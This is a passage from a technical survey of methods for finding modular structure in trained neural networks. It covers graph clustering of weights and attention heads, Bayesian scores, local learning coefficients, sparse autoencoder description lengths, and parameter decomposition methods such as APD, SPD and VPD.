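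With only two clusters, none of the pruned networks beat its shuffles, probably because the best cut divided the network by depth. If weights had the same average size in every layer, cutting an MNIST network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, however the weights were arranged within layers. The measured n-cut was 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks.

### Clusterable or highly unclusterable?

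Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, described pretrained models as "highly unclusterable". The follow-up explains the measurement. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, take one weight matrix at a time, cluster its input and output units together, and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights).

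With k equal clusters chosen at random, C would be about 1/k. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached a C of only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results.

Much of the conflict comes from the use of different baselines. Filan and colleagues asked whether trained networks are more clusterable than shuffled ones, whereas Golechha and colleagues wanted clusters separate enough to study in isolation. A network can meet the first standard without meeting the second. The pruned MNIST networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, but 74% of the weight still left its cluster, so they too would count as highly enmeshed. The chance level of 1/k is also a lenient baseline, because a clustering algorithm can usually do slightly better than that even on a shuffled matrix.

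The measures also differ. Squaring the weights makes a weight three times as large count nine times as much, so a few large weights between clusters can dominate C. The division into layers can improve an n-cut over the whole network but not a score for a single matrix. The studies also differ in pruning, which lowered the n-cut of the MNIST networks from 10.02 to 8.88. The procedure that Golechha and colleagues describe has no pruning step. The two studies agree where they overlap most. Of the 25 unpruned CIFAR-10 networks that Filan and colleagues trained, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles.

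Both teams also trained networks to be clusterable. Filan and colleagues strengthened the initial weights within randomly chosen groups of neurons and weakened those between groups. This lowered the n-cut of pruned MNIST networks to 5.75 with no loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues added C to the training objective, and a small transformer trained this way could solve modular addition with every component completely divided into clusters.

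The clusters were no more specialised than arbitrary groups of units in ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of group were important for particular labels, while in the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, neither kind specialised. The 2024 abstract had reported that clusters learned different and disjoint circuits. However, circuits for individual CIFAR-10 labels contained on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Clustering may therefore make a network easier to trace without making its parts more specialised.

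### Grouping by inputs or by outputs

A graph can also connect units that behave alike, whether or not a weight joins them. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small MNIST classifiers, discarded 21 with poor accuracy, and grouped the units of each hidden layer by maximising Q. They defined similarity in four ways, each with and without normalisation:

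- Two units are similar if their activations vary together across inputs.
- Two units are similar if they respond to the same small changes in the input.
- Two units are similar if changing them has the same effect on the network's outputs.
- Two units are similar if changing one alters how much the other affects the training loss, measured by a second derivative.

The first two measures are upstream and the last two are downstream. Groupings from the two upstream measures usually agreed with each other, as did those from the two downstream measures, but upstream groupings agreed little with downstream ones. Training slightly reduced this disagreement.

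Upstream and downstream measures can group the same hidden units differently, and both groupings can be correct. For example, a network might have two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Units a and b copy the first input, and c and d copy the second. The first output is a + c, and the second is b + d. An upstream measure groups a with b and c with d, because the units in each pair carry the same information. A downstream measure groups a with c and b with d, because the units in each pair affect the same output.

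The graph of weights cannot be used here to choose between the upstream and downstream groupings. Its eight nodes form a ring, and cutting the ring into two halves of four always gives a Q of 0.25 and an n-cut of 0.5. Some of these cuts give the upstream grouping and others give the downstream one.

Dropout raised Q more than any other regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, while the number of clusters barely changed. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They concluded that dropout makes units near-copies of one another, perhaps so that a copy can replace a unit that is switched off. They suggested the same redundancy may explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in the earlier experiments. If so, part of the strongest effect in the table above comes from duplicated units rather than from groups of units with different functions.

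### Communities of attention heads

Recent work applies the same algorithms to language models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, built a graph of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small from the weights alone. Every head adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, from which later heads read. If W is the matrix through which one head writes and R the matrix through which another reads, their coupling is

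C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coupling is high when the later head reads strongly from the directions in which the earlier one writes. A later head can read in three ways, to choose where it attends from, where it attends to, or what it copies, so each pair of heads has three possible channels. Wang kept the 1,051 channels, out of 28,512, whose coupling was exceptional for their type and distance in layers.

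Of the 144 heads, 133 belong to one connected graph with 717 links. Louvain divides it into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Wang repeated the search with nine other random seeds and compared each result with the first partition by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. One run found six communities, and Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. The broad division is fairly stable, but many heads change community between runs.

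A Q of 0.283 is not high for such a graph. *When are networks truly modular?* approximates the maximum Q of a random graph as

0.97 × √((1 − p) / pN),

where N is the number of nodes and p the fraction of possible links that exist. For 133 nodes and 717 links this gives 0.28, and random graphs also tend to reach their maximum at about five communities. The comparison is rough. The formula gives 0.23 rather than 0.208 for the 128-node graph mentioned earlier, and it ignores both the link weights and the fact that heads in the same layer cannot be linked. Wang tests the channels against chance but reports no Q for rewired versions of the graph, which would be the appropriate baseline.

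Better evidence comes from outside the clustering. In all ten runs, one community contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. When Wang froze the outputs of all 30 heads in that community at their averages, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated random text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched by layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the community also matter. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and the result does not explain the other four communities. The method is also less selective in some other models, such as Pythia-2.8B, where the corresponding community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads.

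*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies Louvain to a graph of how attention heads' activity varies together and includes two controls that address these problems. The first reruns the algorithm after randomly swapping the ends of links, keeping the number of links per head the same. The second keeps the communities fixed and shuffles published circuit labels among the heads, to test whether the communities match known circuits better than chance. The controls test different things, since communities can be statistically real without matching any known function.

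### Decoupled modules of neurons

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, partition neurons and input texts at the same time. Each of K modules has a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of texts Sₖ that should activate them strongly. The method first standardises each neuron's activations, so that naturally active neurons don't dominate, and then averages their absolute values over the words of a text. The objective is the product ξ × B, with

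ξ = average activation over all neuron–text pairs in the same module,

B = K ÷ Σ(k) 1/(|Uₖ| |Sₖ|).

Maximising ξ alone tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones. B, a harmonic mean of the module sizes, is small if even one module is tiny. The search starts from a simple clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that gives the highest objective, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

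On three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this search scored higher on the objective than k-means, spectral clustering and three other methods. With ten modules in the largest model, it scored 25.2 million, while the best alternative scored 16.9 million. This comparison tests the search more than the objective, because the alternatives optimise other quantities. In a more independent test, Yu and colleagues described each text by its average activation in each module and trained a linear classifier to predict the text's category, such as mathematics or translation. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right on 75.4% of new texts, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative. With five modules the gap was larger, at 60.0% compared with 52.5%.

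These results show that the modules carry information about topics, but not that the model needs a given module for its topic, since neither test removes a module. The objective also can't be used to choose the number of modules. Going from 5 modules to 20 cuts the number of neuron–text pairs in a typical module by a factor of 16, so B falls by about the same factor whatever structure the network has.

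*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* runs the Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, at several resolutions to propose communities of different sizes before its ablation tests. It therefore doesn't rely on a single score.

### The code implied by a clustering score

Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, show how to compare such methods on one scale. A deterministic clustering algorithm assigns a partition to every graph. For a given partition, one can collect all the graphs to which the algorithm assigns it and draw one at random. This procedure is a generative model, and inferring its groups from a graph returns exactly the algorithm's answer. Anyone who uses the algorithm to draw statistical conclusions therefore implicitly accepts this model.

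For a method that maximises a score S(A, b) of a graph A and a partition b, they derive the probability

P(A, b) = e^(βS(A, b)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the sum of e^(βS) over all possible graphs and partitions. The description length is then

Σ = [ln Z(β) − βS(A, b)] / ln 2 bits,

with β set to the value that makes it shortest. A high score shortens the description, but Z adds the cost of all the other graphs and partitions that could also have scored well. Calculating Z is generally intractable. For scores that depend only on group sizes and the numbers of edges between groups, Peixoto and Kirkley obtain accurate approximations by counting graphs as in a block model.

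Modularity (Q) implies a block model whose groups all have the same size and density. The model's prior on the number of groups is strange, with one peak at a low number and another at a number comparable to the number of nodes. Strict maximisation of Q corresponds to the second peak, which explains why it finds communities in random graphs. In sparse graphs, many intermediate values of Q correspond to longer descriptions than one without groups.

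Their formula for equal groups gives a rough estimate for the attention-head graph. If the links are treated as unweighted, five communities with a Q of 0.283 save about 250 bits on the positions of the 717 links. Stating which head belongs to which community takes about 295 bits, so the grouping makes the description roughly 45 bits longer. A code that included the link weights might reverse this, but the result is consistent with the comparison with random graphs.

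The same conversion lets researchers compare methods on networks where the correct partition is unknown. Peixoto and Kirkley found that the nested block model gave the shortest description for the vast majority of more than 500 real networks, and was close to the best for the rest. The nested model did as well as modularity maximisation on artificial graphs drawn from the model that modularity implies, but modularity maximisation did much worse on graphs drawn from the nested model. A researcher who prefers Louvain for its speed can still calculate the description length of its partition in bits and check whether a block model gives a shorter one.

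The conversion applies only to graphs whose edges are either present or absent, so a trained network needs a threshold first. The score also does not fully determine the description length, because assumptions unrelated to the groups, such as a prior on node degrees, can change the length without changing which partition is best. A fair comparison therefore has to make the same assumptions for every method.

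The conversion also can't identify function. By the rough count above, describing the five communities of attention heads takes more bits than it saves, yet freezing one of them almost eliminated copying. In the network of four hidden units, the partition by input and the partition by output have the same group sizes and edge counts, and so the same implied description length. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a unit's function is defined by what it detects or by what it affects.

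## Bayesian scores for dependency graphs and for parts of the weights

The marginal likelihood can score dependency graphs and parts of the weights, as well as groupings of a wiring graph. It can compare directed graphs that show which units depend on which, using recorded activations as the data. It can also measure how tightly training constrains the weights in one part of the network, using the training set as the data. Neither score returns a partition, because the first evaluates a whole dependency graph and the second evaluates a part that someone has already chosen.

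### Scoring a dependency graph

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops. Each node is a variable, and its probabilities depend only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. For a trained neural network, the nodes could be units or features, and each input would supply one row of data.

The probability of a row is a product with one factor per node, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per node. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), written in bits so that lower is better, the term for a node is

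−log₂ P(node's values | parents' values) + ½ log₂ n × (r − 1)q.

Here n is the number of inputs, r the number of values the node can take, and q the number of combinations of its parents' values. The node's probability table has (r − 1)q free entries. Each takes ½ log₂ n bits to encode, because n observations determine a probability only to within about 1/√n.

Suppose an experimenter records whether two units, u and v, fire on 100 inputs. Both fire on 40 inputs, neither fires on 40, only u fires on 10, and only v fires on 10. Without an edge, each unit takes 100 bits for its values and 3.3 for its probability of firing, or 206.6 bits in total. With an edge from u to v, u still takes 103.3 bits. Since v matches u on 80% of inputs, its values now take only 72.2 bits, and its two probabilities of firing, one for each state of u, take 6.6. The total drops to 182.2 bits, so the edge saves 24.5.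 If the units matched on only 60 inputs, the edge would save 2.9 bits on the values but add 3.3 for the second probability, so the graph without the edge would have the better BIC score.

The Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform score (BDeu) averages over the probabilities in each table instead of estimating them. Its term for a node is

−log₂ ∏(j) { Γ(aⱼ) ÷ Γ(aⱼ + nⱼ) × ∏(k) [Γ(aⱼₖ + nⱼₖ) ÷ Γ(aⱼₖ)] }.

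Γ extends the factorial to fractions, nⱼₖ is the number of inputs on which the parents have combination j and the node has value k, and nⱼ is the total for combination j. The prior acts like imaginary observations added to the real ones. BDeu spreads α imaginary observations evenly over the table, so aⱼₖ = α/(rq) and aⱼ = α/q. *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017) describes the related K2 score, which sets every aⱼₖ to 1, the same flat prior as in the block-model example. With α = 1, the edge from u to v saves 24.0 bits under BDeu, close to the 24.5 under BIC, although in larger problems the best graph can depend heavily on α. Reversing the edge changes neither the BDeu score nor the BIC score.

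Searching takes much less computation when the score is split into one term per node. *Hybrid Bayesian network discovery with latent variables by scoring multiple interventions* (2021) explains that a search changing one edge can reuse most of the terms already computed. Finding the best graph is still NP-hard, so programs usually improve a graph one edge at a time.

### Exact relations and hidden causes

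These scores suit trained networks poorly, first because they limit how many parents a unit can have. With 10,000 inputs, BIC adds a penalty of 6.6 bits for each table entry. The values of an on-off unit take at most 10,000 bits to encode, so its parents can save no more than that, but eleven on-off parents would add about 13,600 bits to the penalty. BIC therefore never gives such a unit more than ten parents, although a unit in a dense layer may have hundreds.

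A unit's activation is also an exact function of the previous layer's activations, while these models expect some noise. Suppose a unit w fires exactly when u does. As a parent of v, w saves the same 24.5 bits as u, and once one is a parent, adding the other saves nothing, so we cannot tell from the activations which of the two v reads from. Exact relations also leave many zero counts in the table, because each combination of parent values always produces the same result. *Beyond Uniform Priors* shows that many zero counts can make BDeu favour extra edges. Modelling the activations as continuous with Gaussian noise avoids the large tables. But when the fit is exact, the likelihood grows without limit as the estimated noise shrinks to zero, and the penalty for parameters stops mattering.

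Hidden common causes add false edges. The counts in the example would also fit if u and v were in the same layer with no connection between them. If each matched a third unit on 89% of inputs and made its errors independently, u and v would match on 80%. A graph that omits the third unit needs an edge between u and v to account for these matches. In a trained network the input is a common cause of every unit, so any graph over a selection of units is likely to contain such edges. An experimenter can check a doubtful edge by setting u by hand and seeing whether v changes, which is easier in a neural network than in most systems that statisticians study.

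Few studies appear to apply these scores to trained networks. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) builds a Bayesian network over features from a trained network's hidden layers. A user can then ask which output label is most probable when an input feature has a given value. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (2022) describes earlier work by Harradon and colleagues, who summarised a neural model as a Bayesian causal model. Both projects use the graph to explain predictions rather than to find modules. Even a correct dependency graph would need a second step, such as a block model, to sort its nodes into groups.

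### The free energy of a trained network

BIC's penalty of ½ log n per parameter assumes that each parameter has its own detectable effect on the data. Neural networks violate this assumption because different weights can produce the same function, as with the rescaled ReLU unit earlier. In a linear unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, the data determine only one number, the product ab, rather than two.

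Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, corrects the price for such redundancy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, average the probability of the training data over weights near the trained ones. The negative logarithm of this average, the free energy, is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss at the trained weights. The first term is the length of the data given the network, and the second is the price of the weights. When every parameter has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters and the formula reduces to BIC. In general 2λ can be treated as an effective number of parameters.

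The coefficient λ, called the local learning coefficient, describes the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights. The table shows three losses that depend on two weights.

| Rise in loss | Trained weights | Area within tolerance ε | λ | Effective parameters |
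|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0, 0 | proportional to ε | 1 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)² | 1, 1 | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b⁴ | 0, 0 | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With a million training examples, log₂ n is about 20, so the weights in these three rows cost about 20, 10 and 5 bits.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding λ exactly generally requires mathematics specific to each model. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling instead. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics starts at the trained weights and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss, a pull back towards the starting point, and a random kick. If the weights it visits have average loss L̄, the estimate is

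λ ≈ (n / log n) × (L̄ − L).

In deep linear networks, where the correct values are known from theory, the estimates were accurate for models of up to 100 million parameters. Theory gives no such values for transformers, so researchers mostly compare estimates with one another.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made the connection with MDL exact by constructing a two-part code. The sender first picks a distribution from a grid that becomes finer as n grows, and distributions that occupy more of the weight space get shorter codewords. This code needs λ log n more bits than a code based on the true distribution, apart from smaller terms. The researchers also rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. For checkpoints from a large part of training,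 the number of values needed to stay within that limit rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates reflect compressibility, but each one describes a whole model.

### Restricting the coefficient to one component

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined coefficient varies one component's weights and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined coefficient measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine the two to estimate how many effective parameters one attention head uses for code.

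They studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated each head's coefficient throughout training, then grouped the resulting curves with k-means. The groups matched a separate classification based on what the heads attend to and what ablating them does. That classification distinguishes heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word), heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common short sequences. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads, ended training with lower coefficients than heads that memorise many sequences.

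Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on the full training data, but the data refinement showed that one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialises in patterns common in code, and the examples where ablating it did the most harm did contain more punctuation and special characters. They also found signs that memorising heads in the first layer begin to support those in the second layer partway through training. Interventions on nested brackets confirmed this change at about the expected time.

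These groups contain heads of the same type, which need not work together. The induction circuit in this model consists of two previous-token heads, a current-token head and two induction heads, so grouping by type splits it into three. The grouping comes from k-means, not from the coefficient, and depends on the whole training history. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently from their final values alone, so a model released without its intermediate checkpoints would be much harder to analyse this way.

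### Susceptibilities

A circuit's heads should respond to the same patterns in the data even if they have different types. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure such responses with susceptibilities. A susceptibility is the change in a component's expected loss when the data distribution gives slightly more weight to a particular example. They calculate it as

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

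where φ is the rise in overall loss from perturbing only that component's weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, L is the average loss, and the covariance is over sampled weights near the trained ones. If perturbations that damage the model overall also damage this prediction in particular, χ is negative, which suggests that the component supports the prediction. A positive χ suggests that it works against the prediction.

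Baker and colleagues computed χ for many tokens and every head in the same 3-million-parameter transformer. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer to find the patterns across heads that account for the most variation between tokens. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. In the second pattern, the five heads of the induction circuit had the opposite sign from the other eleven. If the signs were random, that exact split would appear in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The split also appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds.

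This recovers a circuit more directly than the coefficients do. However, the second pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the third pattern matched previously identified bracket-matching heads less clearly. The researchers also already knew which heads to look for. Someone without that knowledge would have had trouble deciding which patterns to trust and where to draw boundaries between groups.

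Later studies have mostly grouped tokens instead of parts of the network. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped tokens by their susceptibilities and found a previously unnoticed cluster of spaces and line breaks. The map's overall layout was similar in all four seeds. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered 780,000 tokens in context from Pythia-14M, using an algorithm that searches for groups with low conductance. A group's conductance is its term in the normalised cut. They found 510 clusters, including one for multiplication signs and another for asterisks that mark emphasis.

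Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe activations using a few directions at a time, even though the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The clusters also remained more coherent than random sets in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. These results show that the model distinguishes many patterns, but not which heads or weights handle each one.

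Changing the training data tests susceptibilities more strongly. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to choose how to reweight the data, and reports that this can speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used them to predict which training grids would best teach a transformer to generate a connected path across a grid. Retraining confirmed the prediction, but the prediction was about the data rather than the network's parts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the measurements to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

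### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the coefficient on a larger model, Pythia-1B, using a circuit they had identified through interventions alone. The circuit has 26 components that help the model choose the correct closing bracket. Removing the directions that record the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 58–63%.

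They then estimated λ for all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLPs (the layers of ordinary units between attention layers). Ranking these components by λ gave much the same order as ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. These results moderately support using λ to judge which components matter on one artificial task, but they don't support using it more generally.

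They also found that the usual sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this leaves the sampler with almost no information from the data. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to weights that preserve the predictions. Estimates from the usual sampler mainly followed a trend shared by all components. Other methods confirmed the results on the 3-million-parameter model, so these problems do not overturn them, but they are a reason for caution about unrestricted sampling in models with billions of parameters.

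Even a sound estimate counts constrained directions and does not measure importance. During training, changes in this count were almost unrelated to changes in the ablation effects of the 26 circuit components, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by making stronger use of directions that training has already constrained, so the count barely changes.

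Measuring λ for groups of components could in principle help to find modules. Suppose two components each contain one weight, u and v, and the loss is (u + v)². Each weight has a λ of 1/2 on its own, and so does the pair, because opposite changes to u and v cancel. If the loss is instead u² + v², the pair has a λ of 1, the sum of the separate values. For quadratic losses, a group λ that falls short of the sum therefore indicates that the components are coupled. Ji and colleagues measured a shortfall of 5.8% for the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer.

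None of these studies uses the shortfall to search for a partition. Such a search would need a reward for splitting, because putting the whole network in one module leaves no shortfall. It would also need to handle losses that are not quadratic. For example, if the loss is u²v² and both trained weights are zero, each weight has a λ of 0 on its own, but the pair has a λ of 1/2. The joint λ is above the sum of the separate values instead of below it, even though the weights are coupled.

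## Describing a network by the weights it uses on each input

The local learning coefficient measures a part of the network chosen in advance. Parameter decomposition methods instead learn the parts, by searching for pieces of the weights that give a short description of what the network uses on each input. Activations can be described in a similar but simpler way.

### A code for activations

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder picks a few directions from a large dictionary and gives each a strength, and the decoder adds up the scaled directions to approximate a layer's activations. Researchers usually train the autoencoder to keep the number of active directions, L0, small. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector in the data would need only one active direction per input, but it would explain nothing.

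Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description instead of the sparsest one. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active directions and their strengths for each input. With D directions in the dictionary and B bits per strength, each input takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

A published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Identifying the active directions and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits but would reproduce them exactly, whereas the autoencoder captures only 93% of their variance.

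Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary, which has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. That figure is the product of the 7 bits for the strength and the 1,999 bits for the name, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. With this correction, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the extreme dictionary's is now shorter than that of the raw activations. The stronger objection to the extreme dictionary is the size of its decoder, which would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries. The comparison leaves out the decoder because its description length doesn't grow with the number of inputs, but no dataset is large enough to make this decoder's length negligible.

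To apply the rule, the user sets a tolerated reconstruction error and trains autoencoders of different widths and sparsities that meet it. The user then rounds the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows and picks the autoencoder that needs the fewest bits. On handwritten digits, this procedure selected an autoencoder whose directions look like pen strokes that several digits share. Denser autoencoders with smaller dictionaries learned small fragments, and sparser ones with larger dictionaries learned nearly complete digits.

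The shortest description is not always the sparsest. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary could give each feature its own direction, or it could add a third direction for inputs with both features and keep the other two for inputs with only one. The third direction lowers the average number of active directions from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the number of bits needed to state which directions are active from 0.94 to 0.95 per input. If the features occurred together on 8% of inputs, the third direction would shorten this description from 0.94 bits to 0.69. These figures assume separate codes for each direction, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require because they want people to be able to understand one feature without keeping track of all the others.

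The rule only chooses among autoencoders that someone has already trained, so it can require many training runs. A dictionary of activations also doesn't show which weights produce a direction or respond to it.

### The price of a component

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies a similar code to weights in a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD splits the network's weights into C parameter components that add up to the original weights. Each component has an entry for every weight, though most entries can be zero, so a component can span several layers and two components can share a neuron.

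The simplest component is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. It reads one direction from the incoming activations and writes one direction to the output. Recording how strongly each of C such pieces acts on an input takes Cα bits, at α bits per piece. If only a few of them act, it takes fewer bits to list just those, with log₂ C bits to identify each piece and α bits for its strength.

Two pieces that always act together can share a name. They then take log₂ C + 2α bits instead of 2 log₂ C + 2α. Joining pieces in this way produces components of higher rank, where the rank is the number of rank-one pieces needed to build the component, added up over all the matrices. The cost of describing one input is therefore

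L(x) = Σ(active c) [log₂ C + α × rank(P_c)],

where P_c is component c. With 1,024 components and α = 5, two rank-one pieces cost 30 bits apart and 20 bits joined. But when an input needs only one of them, the joined component still costs 20 bits, compared with 15 for the single piece. Joining is worthwhile only for pieces that usually act together. In the derivation α is a number of bits, but in practice the user sets it to control how readily pieces merge.

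This description length counts the bits in the message about each input but not the bits needed to specify the components, so it is only one part of a two-part code.

### What APD trains instead

Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent cannot minimise the cost directly. APD trains with three substitutes:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
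- The minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k most influential components and measures how far the output moves.
- The simplicity loss adds up the singular values of each active component, raised to a power p below 1. Singular values are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix.

The result differs substantially from a code length. The user fixes k in advance, so training measures how well k components perform, not how many an input needs. The simplicity loss depends on the size of the weights, while rank does not. With p = 1/2, dividing a component's weights by four halves its simplicity loss and leaves its rank unchanged, so training can lower the loss by shrinking components. The gradient estimates can also be wrong. When an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one position,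 small changes have almost no effect, but removing a component could have a large effect.

The total is a weighted sum of two errors and a size penalty, not a number of bits, so it lacks the Bayesian interpretation that proper codes have.

### A lookup table with a short code

Even the idealised description length has a loophole, which Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately useless decomposition. Each training input x gets its own low-rank component, and a network with only that component's weights gives the original output on x. One more component, which no input uses, is the original weights minus the sum of the other components.

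With a million inputs, each description takes about 20 bits to name its component, plus α bits per rank. The components add up to the network and reproduce every training output exactly. But they are a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build them without looking inside the network, and they would be useless for new inputs.

Part of the problem is that the code leaves out the bits needed to describe the components. Those bits become negligible on a large dataset only if the number of components stops growing, and a lookup table grows with every input. Counting them would rule out the lookup table, but not every spurious answer. A small, unrelated network that happened to give the same outputs could serve as a single component, with the rest of the weights in a component that no input uses. That would add few bits to the description of the components.

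Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a stricter test for when an input does not use a component. Removing the unused components, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. The lookup table fails this test because keeping another input's component in the network while it processes x would generally change the output. The test also lets explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of many. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, a network built from both sets should still produce the right output on both inputs.

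*Interpretability in Parameter Space* already states this requirement, but APD's training runs only one reduced network per input, with all components outside the top k removed. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so APD could treat both as unused, even though removing either one alone changes the output by 5.

### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method that removes components in many combinations during training and uses much less memory than APD. Every APD component is as large as the whole network, but SPD learns subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single matrix. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent consists of a read direction and a write direction, which together take 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more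 subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can separate features in superposition.

Each training step works as follows:

1. A small auxiliary network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, from how strongly the input activates its read direction.
2. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r.
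3. It runs the network with the altered weights and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises the importances themselves, through the sum of g^p.

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can be scaled to anywhere between full strength and zero. SPD could avoid all damage by setting every g to 1, but it penalizes importances, so g stays high only where randomly shrinking the subcomponent would change the output. Two subcomponents that cancel each other must therefore both count as important. A faithfulness loss like APD's keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

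Unlike APD, SPD does not need a value for k or gradient estimates of importance. It is also closer to the idealised cost in one respect, because all subcomponents have rank one and names of about the same length. The cost is therefore proportional to the number in use, which the sum of g^p approximates. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some where APD had failed. These experiments did not group subcomponents from different matrices, because the right groups were already known.

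### Worst-case ablation

Random removal was too weak a test for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition using only random removals, they could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the reconstruction worse than random.

Random tests can miss this. Suppose an input leaves 1,000 subcomponents unused, and that 500 of them raise an output by 0.01 each while the other 500 lower it by 0.01 each. With all of them present, the effects cancel. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.09. Removing exactly the 500 that lower it changes the output by 5, but random sampling would essentially never find that combination.

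Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the successor to SPD, therefore adds an adversary that adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. VPD trains the decomposition on these masks as well as random ones. It also puts whatever the subcomponents fail to capture in each matrix into a remainder, so that the subcomponents and the remainder sum exactly to the matrix. VPD always treats this remainder as unimportant, and the adversary can remove it too.

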